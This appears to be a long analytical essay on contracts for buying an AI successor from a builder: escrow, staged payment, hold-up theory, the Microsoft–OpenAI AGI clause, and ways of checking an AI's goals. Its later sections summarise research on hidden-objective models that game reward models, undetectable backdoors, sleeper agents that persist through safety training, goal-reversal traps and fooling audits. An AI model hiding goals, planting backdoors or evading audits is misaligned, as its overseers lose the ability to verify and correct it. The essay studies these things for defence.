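Pagnia and colleagues say a third party needs to be trustworthy and available. It is trustworthy if the parties know what procedure it follows, which in practice means trusting the experts who inspected it. It is available if it keeps its records and eventually responds to every request. A successor powerful enough to overrule the third party could make it untrustworthy and unavailable.

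If the holder waited until after the handover, the inspector could see how the successor behaves when nobody can stop it, but the successor could also influence the verdict. It would have a reason to do so whichever goals it has. A successor with the builder's goals wants the holder to pay the builder. One with the payer's goals wants a refund, unless it also cares about keeping the payer's promises.

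Suppose the inspector makes no mistakes, but the successor has a probability c of overruling the holder. An honest builder then averages 80(1 − c) units, and a cheating one averages 60 + 80c. The builder has reason to be honest only if c is at most 12.5%. For a successor stronger than everyone else, c would almost certainly exceed that limit.

If the holder instead pays before the handover, the successor can't affect whether the payment is released. The inspector must then judge the successor by what it does while people can still control it, and the holder must make sure that the builder doesn't change the successor between the inspection and the handover. The builder still risks the successor taking back the payment later.

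A much stronger holder could act after the handover. Forethought considers an enforcer that the United States and China would build together, with enough military force to stop either from breaking an agreement. It points out that capturing this enforcer would become "the highest-stakes game in town", which is one reason the world has never had one. It thinks the risk of capture might be smaller if AI systems controlled the enforcer, because the two countries could design those systems together and make their motives hard to alter and easy to check.

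An enforcer could help the payer, but it would need to be at least as powerful as the successor, and the parties would have to be sure of its goals too. If they knew how to check the goals of an AI that powerful, they could use the same method on the successor. The enforcer could still be useful for paying the builder after the handover. It would also be easier to trust if the parties built it together and gave it a much simpler task than the successor's.

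### Wealth that does not exist yet

Escrow can't hold wealth that the payer doesn't yet have, as Forethought notes, and the payer may expect to become rich only through the successor. Suppose the payer owns 10 units today, deposits them all, and promises another 70 from the 100 that the successor will bring. Even with a perfect check, an honest builder can be sure of only 10 units, when it could have had 60 by building for itself.

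If the builder thinks the payer will hand over the other 70 units with probability s, it expects 10 + 70s for honest work. To choose honest work, it needs s to be at least 71%. With no escrow, it would need a 75% chance of receiving the full 80, so the 10-unit deposit hardly helps. If the payer could deposit 50 units and promise 30, the builder would need only a 33% chance of receiving the 30. The builder can do without trust only if the deposit is at least 60 units.

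The payer might do better to deposit something that will rise in value. Forethought imagines governments auctioning new resources, such as rights to sunlight or distant stars, for money that people already have. The radio spectrum is a precedent. Nobody could own it in the early twentieth century, but the first American auction of spectrum licences later raised more than $600 million. If the 10 units in escrow could buy 80 units of resources at such an auction, they would cover the whole price. The courts and property rights that gave the deposit its value would have to survive until then.

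Governments might instead give the new resources away after the parties have made their deal. Today's wealth could then be a tiny fraction of the total, so the payer would have to promise part of its future share. Forethought doubts that courts would enforce this. In most common-law countries, a person generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and to protect sellers, the law restricts the sale of even guaranteed future income. The remaining source of payment is the successor's own output, which a third party can't hold in escrow until the successor has produced it.

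## Does paying in stages help?

Staged payment divides the price into instalments, each due after a step of the work. In the worked example, the payer could split the 80 units into eight instalments of 10. The builder would collect 10 units after each eighth of the work, with the last 10 due when it delivered the successor.

A payer that owes the whole price on delivery gains 80 units by defaulting. With instalments of 10 units, it has already paid 70 when it receives the successor, so defaulting then gains it only 10. If it defaults earlier, it saves 10 units on work the builder has already done, but the builder then stops. A sanction of slightly more than 10 units is therefore enough to deter default at every stage. A deposit of that size, held by a third party and forfeited if the payer missed a payment, would be enough. With 80 instalments of 1 unit, the payer's dislike of breaking its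 word might be enough.

Without any sanction, the deal fails however small the instalments are. After the eighth and last step, the payer has everything it wanted, so it keeps the last 10 units. The builder expects this and refuses to do that step. The payer then has no reason to pay the seventh instalment, since no more work will follow. The same reasoning rules out each earlier step, so the builder never starts. Economists call this unravelling, and it also happens in a series of deals with a known end.

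### When does the builder give up control?

Building costs nothing in the example, so what the builder sacrifices is a successor worth 60 units to it. Whether paying in instalments makes the builder stick to the deal depends on when it makes that sacrifice.

Suppose the builder sets the successor's goals in a single operation at the end. By then it has collected 70 units. If it honors the deal, it gets another 10, and if it cheats, it keeps an AI worth 60. It therefore cheats and ends up with 130 units. The payer loses 70, almost as much as if it had paid the full price in advance.

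The payer could hold back more of the price until the end, but this increases its own temptation to default.

| Last payment | Payer's gain from not making it | Builder's gain from cheating at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 |

The two gains always add up to at least 60, so staging mostly moves the temptation from one party to the other. This can still help. If a court could penalize either party by at most 35 units, it couldn't enforce a deal paid entirely at the start or entirely at the end, but it could enforce one with a last payment of 30, provided it always detected a breach.

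Staging helps much more if control of the successor also passes in stages. Suppose the builder irrevocably hands over an eighth of the control at each step. The builder values each eighth at 7.5 units and receives 10 for it, so it has no reason to withhold one as long as it expects to be paid. The deal then needs only a sanction that deters the payer from withholding an instalment of 10.

A payer that is poor today could also afford this arrangement if each eighth began producing resources as soon as the payer received it. The payer would spend 10 units on the first eighth, earn 12.5 from it, and use that income to buy the next.

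The builder might divide control by handing over computing power a little at a time, or by making several smaller AIs and selling them one by one. But it is hard to make each transfer irrevocable. Suppose that whoever controls more than half of the computing power can seize the rest. After three steps, the builder has been paid 30 units and still controls five eighths of the computing power. It cheats, because taking back what it has sold would leave it with the 30 units and a successor worth 60, for a total of 90, while completing the deal would leave it with only 80.

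The payer would be no safer to deal with, because if it ever reached five eighths, it could take the remaining three eighths without paying. Of the eight steps, only the one that transfers the majority would then be decisive. Staging can replace trust only to the extent that the parties can divide control into parts that each of them can keep.

### Hold-up and gradual investment

Economists call it hold-up when one party makes an investment it can't recover and the other exploits this to avoid paying for it. A factory might build a machine that makes parts for only one customer. Once the machine is built, the customer can insist on a lower price. A factory that expects this may not build it.

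In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) study a particularly severe case of the problem. A seller spends an amount k on an investment that is worth u(k) to a buyer, and each extra unit of spending adds less value than the last. Both can see how much the seller has spent, but neither can prove it in court. The buyer gets the benefit whether or not it pays. If the seller had to invest everything at once and then wait for payment, the buyer would pay nothing, so the seller would not invest.

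The model then lets the seller invest in instalments. The seller makes a small investment, the buyer sees it and pays, and the relationship then ends by chance with probability θ. Otherwise, they go on to another instalment. If either defaults, they never deal with each other again.

The buyer now pays because it wants the investments still to come. It will pay for an instalment only if it costs no more than the buyer expects to gain from the rest of the relationship. As the investment nears its limit, the buyer has less left to gain, so the instalments have to shrink.

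Pitchford and Snyder calculate the sequence that produces the largest total gain. In it, the buyer repays exactly what the seller spends, and the total investment after instalment t, written kₜ, satisfies

u(kₜ) = H + kₜ₋₁/(1 − θ).

Here H is the largest possible value of u(k) − k/(1 − θ), which is also the buyer's expected gain, at the start, from the whole relationship.

In the numerical example, u(k) is 2√k and θ is 10%. The best investment would be 1, which is worth 2 to the buyer, a gain of 1. H is 0.9, and the first instalment is the investment worth exactly 0.9 to the buyer, or about 0.20. A buyer that refuses to pay for it keeps a benefit of 0.9, which is also what it can expect on average if it pays, so it has just enough reason to continue. The formula gives the following sequence.

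| Instalment | Size | Total invested | Gain so far, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 91% |

Because the early instalments are the largest, an early breakdown does limited damage. On average the parties achieve 90% of the best possible gain, whereas investing everything at once would have achieved nothing. As the risk of breakdown approaches zero, the average approaches 100%.

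The result shows that paying in stages can work, but not that it will. The game also has an equilibrium in which the seller never invests because it expects no payment, and the buyer never pays because it expects no further investment. The parties need some reason to expect the better equilibrium.

### Applying this to the successor

Pitchford and Snyder's reasoning shows that eight equal instalments would be a poor choice even if the deal had no other weakness. The payer buys each eighth of the work for 10 units and makes a net gain of 2.5. After the fifth step, it owes 10 units but can gain only 7.5 from the remaining three steps. It would therefore stop paying, even if it were certain the builder would finish.

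The parties can avoid this by making each step smaller than the last. Suppose they can divide control as finely as they like, the full price is still 80 units, and no chance event interrupts the deal. The builder first hands over 20% of the control, for which the payer owes 16 units. The remaining 80% will cost the payer 64 units and be worth 80 to it. That gain of 16 equals what it owes now, so it has just enough reason to pay. The next steps are 16% of the control, then 12.8%, and so on, each a fifth smaller than the one before.

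If the deal has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step, later steps are worth less to the payer, and the first step can be only about 11%. A higher price also requires smaller steps, because the payer has more to gain by defaulting and less by continuing. With a 10% risk of breakdown, no sequence of steps works at a price of 90 or more.

The scheme works only because the steps can go on shrinking forever. If the parties knew that the tenth step would be the last, the payer would withhold the tenth payment and the deal would unravel as before. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, the parties' relationship almost certainly ends at some point, but they never know in advance which instalment will be the last.

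The handover could be a known last step. If both parties can predict that the successor will be beyond anyone's control after the sixth step, the payer has no reason to make the sixth payment, because its successor could take the rest without buying it. The deal then unravels backward from that step. Uncertainty about the timing of the handover would help only if each party still had enough to lose at every step before it.

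Even a small fixed cost per step can create a last step. Suppose inspecting each transfer costs 1 unit. The deal creates 40 units, so a step is worth taking only if it transfers at least 2.5% of the control. In the sequence that starts at 20%, the tenth step transfers about 2.7% and the eleventh would transfer about 2.1%. Both parties can work out that they will stop after the tenth. Pitchford and Snyder say their result depends crucially on observation and repayment being costless, and warn that some investments can't be divided finely.

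A little goodwill can keep a project with a known end from unravelling. Pitchford and Snyder suggest that a seller might, for example, hammer in the last nail for free. They also point to experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot of money or pass it on. Backward induction predicts that the first player will take the money at once, but people usually pass it on for several rounds.

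In the successor example, the payer would owe about 2.1 units for the tenth and last step. A sanction or sense of honour worth slightly more than that would keep it paying at every step, whereas eight equal instalments would require one worth 10 units. The payer would end up with 89% of the control and the builder with the rest. An AI that cared only about its own goals might have no such sense of honour, and how people play for small sums of money may not predict how it would behave.

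Governments already use similar contracts for construction. Pitchford and Snyder mention projects, from passenger rail in Atlanta to affordable housing in Baltimore, in which the buyer orders work in stages and can stop if the last stage was done poorly. The threat to stop works because a dissatisfied city can hire another contractor. It would work less well if each completed stage made the contractor stronger than the city.

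They also contrast their model with one that D. V. Neher published in 1999, in which an investor funds a new company in stages. The growing company serves as collateral, which strengthens the investor's position, so the instalments can eventually get larger. A builder that sells control of a successor has less to withhold after every step, so its position weakens.

### Growing in step

Forethought considers a related arrangement for the United States and China, which it calls iterative growth. The two powers agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gains a decisive advantage. If one grows too fast or starts to take more than its share, the other retaliates. Neither has to hand over everything at once, and each responds to small breaches while it still can.

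Forethought gives three conditions for paying in stages to work. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough. Growth must stay balanced, so that no single defection can be decisive. And both sides must be patient enough to value future cooperation.

Patience can't make up for a lack of balance. Suppose cooperation is worth 5 units a year to each side, but a single defection could win all 10,000 units in Forethought's example. The prospect of another 5 units a year would hardly deter a side from defecting, however patient it was.

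The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the main precedent. The SALT and START treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections to check what weapons each side had. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, because a country that could block a counterattack would have less to fear from attacking first. Forethought suggests that AI powers might similarly keep a way to disable each other's systems, even if using it meant losing their own. But it worries that this arrangement could be too fragile, since one side might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away.

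Missiles and their silos are large enough to count by satellite. Copies of a computer program are much easier to hide, so the observability condition could be harder to meet for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Inspectors might find it easier to count data centres and the chips inside them.

A purchase also conflicts with the condition of balance. The two powers try to keep the ratio between them constant, but each step of a purchase moves control from the builder to the payer, until one party can ignore the other. They could avoid this by stopping at a stable division, such as half the control each. If full control costs 80 units, the payer would pay 40 for its half. The builder would end up with 70 units and the payer with 10, so each would gain 10 instead of 20.

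### Renegotiating in stages

The parties could instead divide the agreement itself into stages, which Forethought calls staged renegotiation. A first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commit the parties to negotiate about the rest towards the end of that time. This limits the harm if they misjudge what they are signing, perhaps because they don't fully understand or trust their AI systems' advice. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

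Forethought raises two objections. First, if one side has become more powerful by the time the two renegotiate, it will demand better terms, and the parties will lose much of what they could have gained from a longer agreement. In Forethought's example of two powers, a shift from even odds to 99% for one side would cut the surplus from 98% of all resources to less than 9%. Second, both sides will know when the agreement expires, so each may race to be in the strongest position by then, and the race could destroy the agreement early.

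Both objections are stronger when applied to a successor. Suppose the builder agreed that the AI would serve the payer for 20 years, and that they would then renegotiate its goals. If the builder handed over the AI in year five, it would have nothing to bargain with in year 20. The AI would also have the payer's goals by then, and so would have reason to resist changing them. A time limit could bind the successor only if the builder had designed it from the start to have the goal of respecting that limit.

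### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

Staged agreements need milestones, and for several years Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract in which important rights depended on an AI milestone. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion to help it build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI planned to license some of its pre-AGI technologies to Microsoft, but not AGI itself. The contract later became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

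VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached that point, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. The seller could therefore end the buyer's rights to its most valuable product by its own declaration, which was a risk because the seller had a stake in the decision.

The definition also leaves a lot of room to argue about which work counts and how to measure performance. A second agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, although it is harder to prove that a system could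 earn $100 billion before it has done so.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

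Under the new terms, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that AGI had arrived, but the conflict of interest remained. Such a decision would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research, so OpenAI stood to gain from it and Microsoft to lose. The choice of experts and criteria would therefore matter a great deal, but The Decoder reported that the companies had disclosed neither. The extension to 2032 reduced the risk to Microsoft, which would no longer lose everything at once.

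In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed. Two months later they revised the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reported that the deal had eliminated it. The Decoder, citing The Information, traced the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, so problems with the milestone may not have prompted the change.

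Fixed payment dates and a cap on the total avoid a dispute about whether AGI exists, since anyone can check the date and add up the payments. They don't work for an agent buying a successor, because its instalments have to depend on what the builder has built.

The AGI milestone would not have been the condition the payer needs, because it depended on what a system can do, not on its goals. An AI that served the builder could outperform humans at most valuable work, or earn $100 billion, as well as one that served the payer. If an expert panel had confirmed either achievement, a cheating builder would have received the instalment just as an honest one would.

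## Can the payer check which goals the AI has?

An inspector who decides whether the builder gets paid has to find out whose goals the successor has. With 80 units in escrow, the inspector's two error rates can total at most 25%.

If the successor is an ordinary computer program, the inspector must establish that the code under inspection is the code that will run, that this code will pursue the payer's goals, and that it will keep doing so. A builder that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these three checks. If the checks miss 5%, 10% and 40% of the attempts aimed at them, a builder that knows these rates will target the third check and succeed 40% of the time.

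### Is this the code that will run?

A builder can show the payer a good program and run a different one. Even a mathematical proof that the program shown serves the payer wouldn't help, since the proof wouldn't cover the program the builder runs.

An inspector could try to observe which code a machine is running, since this is a physical fact. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggests attaching instruments to the processor, copying its memory and reconstructing the program from the copy, but concedes that this is unrealistic for the hardware that runs today's AI systems. Inspecting a random sample of parts would take less work but would be unreliable, because parts that look harmless separately can have a hidden function together.

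Watching an AI being built may be easier than checking a finished one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two AI systems that create a third to serve them both. They need to check the new AI's goals only during its construction, which he thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. In 2009 Dai reported Tim Freeman's proposal for how an agent could use this to prove which code it runs. The agent agrees to be replaced by a new agent, and both parties monitor the construction to confirm that the new agent runs the stated code. The old agent then gives the new one all its resources and shuts down.

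A purchase is simpler because the successor is new and nobody has to shut down. The parties would agree on the code, each keep a copy, and watch the same machines load it. They would first have to check the machines, since a chip with a hidden function could undermine any program. Governments already worry about such chips in the computers they buy. Chips designed so that outsiders can check them might be slower or more expensive.

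The location of the inspection also matters. If the payer inspects the builder's premises, the builder controls the surroundings and risks exposing other secrets. On neutral ground, neither party controls the surroundings and both have less to hide. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a design by Cankaya for a building whose data connections both parties can monitor. All data enters and leaves as light through optical splitters, which contain no electronics that could alter the signal. Each party receives its own copy and processes it on its own computers, so neither has to connect its equipment to the other's.

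Rivals have developed verification methods together before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked on ways to verify limits on nuclear testing. In 1988 each country measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The builder and payer could similarly try out a method together on a small AI before relying on it for the successor.

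But watching one building doesn't reveal what the builder does elsewhere. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion points out that even records good enough to prove that a machine ran certain code can't prove that no other code was running at the same time. To rule out a second, secret successor, the payer has to know the builder's total computing power.

If the payer knows how much computing power the builder has, it could keep the spare power busy. Suppose the builder has 100 units and the agreed program uses 70. The payer could demand that the builder use the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. A builder that found a way to solve the puzzles twice as fast would have 15 units left for a secret project. Standard hardware would make such tricks harder. The contributor who proposed the scheme could imagine its use only for short periods or between very unequal parties,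 because an agent with no spare capacity is vulnerable.

### What will the code do?

Once the payer has the right code, it still has to work out what the code does, and reading it is a poor safeguard. *Constructability*, an essay on AI written as plain code, recommends the Underhanded C Contest as a lesson in auditing code from a clever, untrusted author. Entrants write programs that misbehave but look harmless to a reader, and the winning entries show how much an expert can overlook.

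The payer might therefore want a program that could correctly check any successor's goals. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules this out. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether a program serves the payer, and let H be a program that does. Take any other program, M, and write a new program that first runs M, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like H. If M eventually stops, the new program serves the payer. If M runs forever, the new program never acts, so it doesn't serve the payer. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M, so the perfect checker can't exist.

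The payer may still be able to check the AI, because the theorem concerns every possible program and the payer is buying only one. A checker can give correct verdicts on some programs and answer "don't know" for the rest, which the payer can refuse. An honest builder can also write only programs whose behaviour it can prove, and deliver the proof with the code. The computer scientist George Necula proposed this arrangement for ordinary software in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the customer's computer only has to check each step.

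Writing such proofs has taken a lot of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The machine-checked proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem in algebra took six years and about 150,000 lines. But language models can now write proofs of this kind, which could greatly reduce the work. The payer wouldn't need to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a separate program would check it.

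The payer would still need to trust the separate program that checks the proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that the reliability everyone assumes in these tools is "at least somewhat flawed". A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Lean, the most popular tool, lets users modify almost every step in turning what they write into a formal proof. A builder with 60 units to gain would have good reason to search for such a bug. The payer could require the proof to pass several independently written checkers.

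Builders may also refuse to reveal their code. *Verification across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (2016), a presentation at Carnegie Mellon University of a method first published in 2007, observes that software verification usually assumes that the author and the inspector trust each other, as they might within one organisation. In this method, the customer and the supplier share control of a server. The customer decides which checks it runs on the code, and the supplier controls what it may send out, so the customer learns the results without seeing the code.

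The hardest part is deciding what to prove. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a written specification requires, and nobody has such a specification for the payer's goals. The builder could prove something more limited, such as that the program never changes the file that stores its goals, but the program could still misread that file.

### Trusting a mind as capable as one's own

An agent that relies on proof faces a further problem when it tries to approve another agent that also relies on proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

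Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms, T. A successor whose every action the agent could foresee would be of little use, so the agent has to prove in general that if the successor proves from T that an action will achieve the goal, the action really will achieve it.

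A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this check. It applies to any set of axioms T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. So if T could prove that all its own proofs were reliable, it would prove that sentence for every statement P, and so would prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. Therefore, if T is free of contradictions, it can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

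The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, if T proves those axioms reliable. But the successor faces the same limit, so each generation must use weaker axioms than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this, each with drawbacks.

The payer is better placed than the agent in this example because it could use stronger axioms than the successor's to approve the successor. The obstacle would return when the successor rewrote itself after the handover, because only the successor could then check the new version. An agent could avoid Löb's theorem by accepting high confidence instead of proof, but the small risks would add up. If each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the payer's goals, 1,000 rewrites would have about a 63% chance of corrupting them at least once.

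*Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, argues that trusting a successor and trusting another agent are the same problem. In both cases, an agent needs to know that a mind as complex as its own, which it can't fully understand, will do what the agent wants. Any good theory of cooperation between AI systems would then also explain how one AI can safely modify itself, but neither problem could be much easier than the other.

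Commenters objected that the two cases differ in what the agent can observe. An AI that builds its own successor can put it in a simulated world and examine every part, so nobody can show the builder false code, but an AI that meets a stranger may see only what the stranger wants it to see. The reply was that even an agent with complete access to the code is still uncertain about what the code implies.

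A purchase combines the two. Someone else builds the successor, but it doesn't exist yet when the parties make their deal, so the payer could monitor its construction and see nearly as much as a maker sees. The payer would then no longer have to worry about false code, but would still face the difficulty every maker faces in checking an AI's goals.

### Will it stay that way?

Even if the inspector has the right code and it serves the payer's goals today, the builder could have arranged for the goals to change later. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants others to believe it has permanently changed its goals. It does change them, but first hides something that will restore the old goals after a time. The AI won't want the old goals back once it has the new ones, so the change back has to be involuntary.

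This kind of cheating is hard to detect by questioning the AI or watching its behaviour, because the AI really does have the payer's goals until the change. The inspector would have to find the hidden mechanism in the program or in something that can alter the program.

The successor could help with the check, because an AI with the payer's goals would see a return to the builder's goals as a disaster and would search for anything that might cause it. Miller and colleagues expect most AI systems that change their goals to take such precautions. In their story, the AI considers destroying itself in case its past self has left a trap, but decides the risk is too small to justify it.

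Suppose the inspector misses the hidden mechanism and the builder collects its 80 units. If the successor later finds the mechanism and only removes it, the builder keeps the payment and has lost nothing by trying. If the successor also takes back the payment, the builder risks losing both the payment and the successor, so a 43% chance of discovery is again enough to deter it. This deterrent works only if the successor would leave an honest builder's payment alone, and the builder has no guarantee of that.

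Searching for traps also uses resources that the successor could have put toward the payer's other goals, so a successor from a builder with a bad reputation is worth less even when it is sound. If the search took 15 of the successor's 100 units, the most the payer would offer would fall to 85.

Even without a hidden mechanism, an AI that keeps learning after delivery will differ from the version the inspector approved. The parties could freeze the AI until the handover and check that its fingerprint matches the approved version's, but if they froze it permanently, they would lose most of the value of an AI that improves itself.

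### When nobody wrote the goals down

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but nobody sets the weights by hand or labels what each one does, so an inspector with a complete copy of the network would still find no line that states its goals.

The main obstacle here is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A network of fixed size produces each piece of output in a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many inputs of a given length, so an inspector could in principle try them all. But a model that reads 1,000 word-pieces at a time, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length, so the inspector has to test a tiny sample or reason about the weights.

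Proofs about weights are hard partly because networks contain so much noise. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross explains that a network may contain many small quantities that roughly cancel out. Proving that they do nothing is difficult because the proof has to cover the worst case.

For instance, suppose a network adds up 10,000 terms, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. The total will be within 2 of zero about 95% of the time. But if the proof can't rule out every term having the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 100. Gross was advising projects that tried to train networks to suppress the noise, so that the resulting networks would be easier to prove things about. A builder could deliver such a network if the payer would accept any resulting loss in performance.

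### What audits have found

Without a proof, an inspector has to gather evidence about the network's goals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to have an objective that it would not readily admit to, then asked four teams of researchers who didn't know how it had been trained to find out what was wrong with it.

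The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that score an AI's answers during training. It tried to do this by exploiting errors they were said to have, even when this made its answers worse for the user. One of these fictional errors was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three-day limit. They searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

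Three successes out of three is encouraging for a payer with full access, but the sample is small. Teams that succeeded only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 20. To be equally confident that auditors miss no more than 25% of cheats, the payer would need to see 11 successes in a row. All four teams also examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

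AI systems can carry out such investigations much more cheaply. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an AI investigator. It identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another AI combined the findings of many investigations. Even the combined approach missed the objective 58% of the time, which is more than twice the escrow deal's limit for both kinds of error together.

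Repeating an audit catches more cheats but also rejects more honest work. Suppose each audit independently catches 42% of cheats and wrongly rejects 5% of honest work, and the payer rejects a successor that fails any of them. Four audits would miss 11% of cheats and reject 19% of honest work, and these two error rates add up to 30%. No number of audits gets the total down to 25%. If each audit rejected only 2% of honest work, four would be enough, with a total of 19%. Real audits might not be independent, because a builder that had learned to fool one could probably fool the next.

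*AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of test cases, contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties. The researchers found that how hard a model was to audit depended greatly on how it had acquired its hidden behaviour, and that training it not to confess made auditing harder still. Their AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied questions, while several tools for examining its internal workings helped less than expected. This qualifies the lesson of the four teams, since access to the weights helps only an investigator that knows how to use them.

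Researchers created all these test cases to learn about auditing. A real builder would be 60 units better off if the inspector failed, and could test its successor against every published audit before delivering it.

### Planted behaviour that nobody can detect

An inspector may fail even with full access to the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier training a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that no practical test could find. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only on inputs the supplier has chosen.

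The proof has two parts. If the customer can only submit inputs and read outputs, the supplier can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. For certain simpler kinds of network, the backdoor remains undetectable even when the customer has all the weights and training data. Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Much of the internet's security depends on similar assumptions, so the payer can't count on their being false.

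The result for customers with full access doesn't cover the large networks behind today's leading AI systems. It also shows what a supplier could do, but not how often suppliers do it or how an ordinary network acquires bad goals. It still matters to the payer because the builder chooses the successor's design, and a cheating builder would prefer one that makes the cheating impossible to detect. The payer should therefore have a say in the design before the work starts.

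The customer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed methods for this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. One applies when the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that the answer for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their answers. If the customer fears that the model might misbehave on an input x, it can pick a random input r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first to get the answer for x.

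Each question looks random by itself, so the model never receives x and can't react to it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, both answers are correct at least 98% of the time. The customer can repeat the procedure with other random inputs and take the most common result, without needing to know whether x would have triggered anything.

The method works only if the correct answers have a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for linear rules, polynomials and one other mathematically convenient class. The correct answers to "What would a loyal servant of the payer do here?" have no such structure. For example, the payer can't add a random number to a request for a factory and then correct for it in the factory that the successor builds. The approach might protect narrow parts of the successor's work, such as numerical predictions.

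The payer could also retrain the successor to try to overwrite anything the builder had planted, but the evidence on this is discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well except when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the bad behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Some of the training taught models to recognise the cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

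MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that, in the same kind of model, a simple measurement of the network's internal activity was nearly always higher when the model was about to misbehave than when it wasn't. They warned that this might work only because of how these models were made. The measurement also gives a warning only when the model is about to misbehave, which would be too late if the successor waited until after the handover.

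### Can the builder prove how it trained the AI?

The payer could check how the builder trained the network instead of examining the finished network. A cryptographic proof of training shows that the builder produced the delivered weights by running a stated training procedure on a stated set of data. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the data or the weights.

These proofs take far longer to produce than to check. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a system on an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. The builder's computer needed at least 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. The customer could check the proof in about a tenth of a second, however many steps it covered.

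At that speed, proving a training run of 100,000 steps one step at a time would take almost three years. A model with a trillion weights would be 100,000 times larger. Better methods and more computers would help, but the technique was far from covering a leading AI system.

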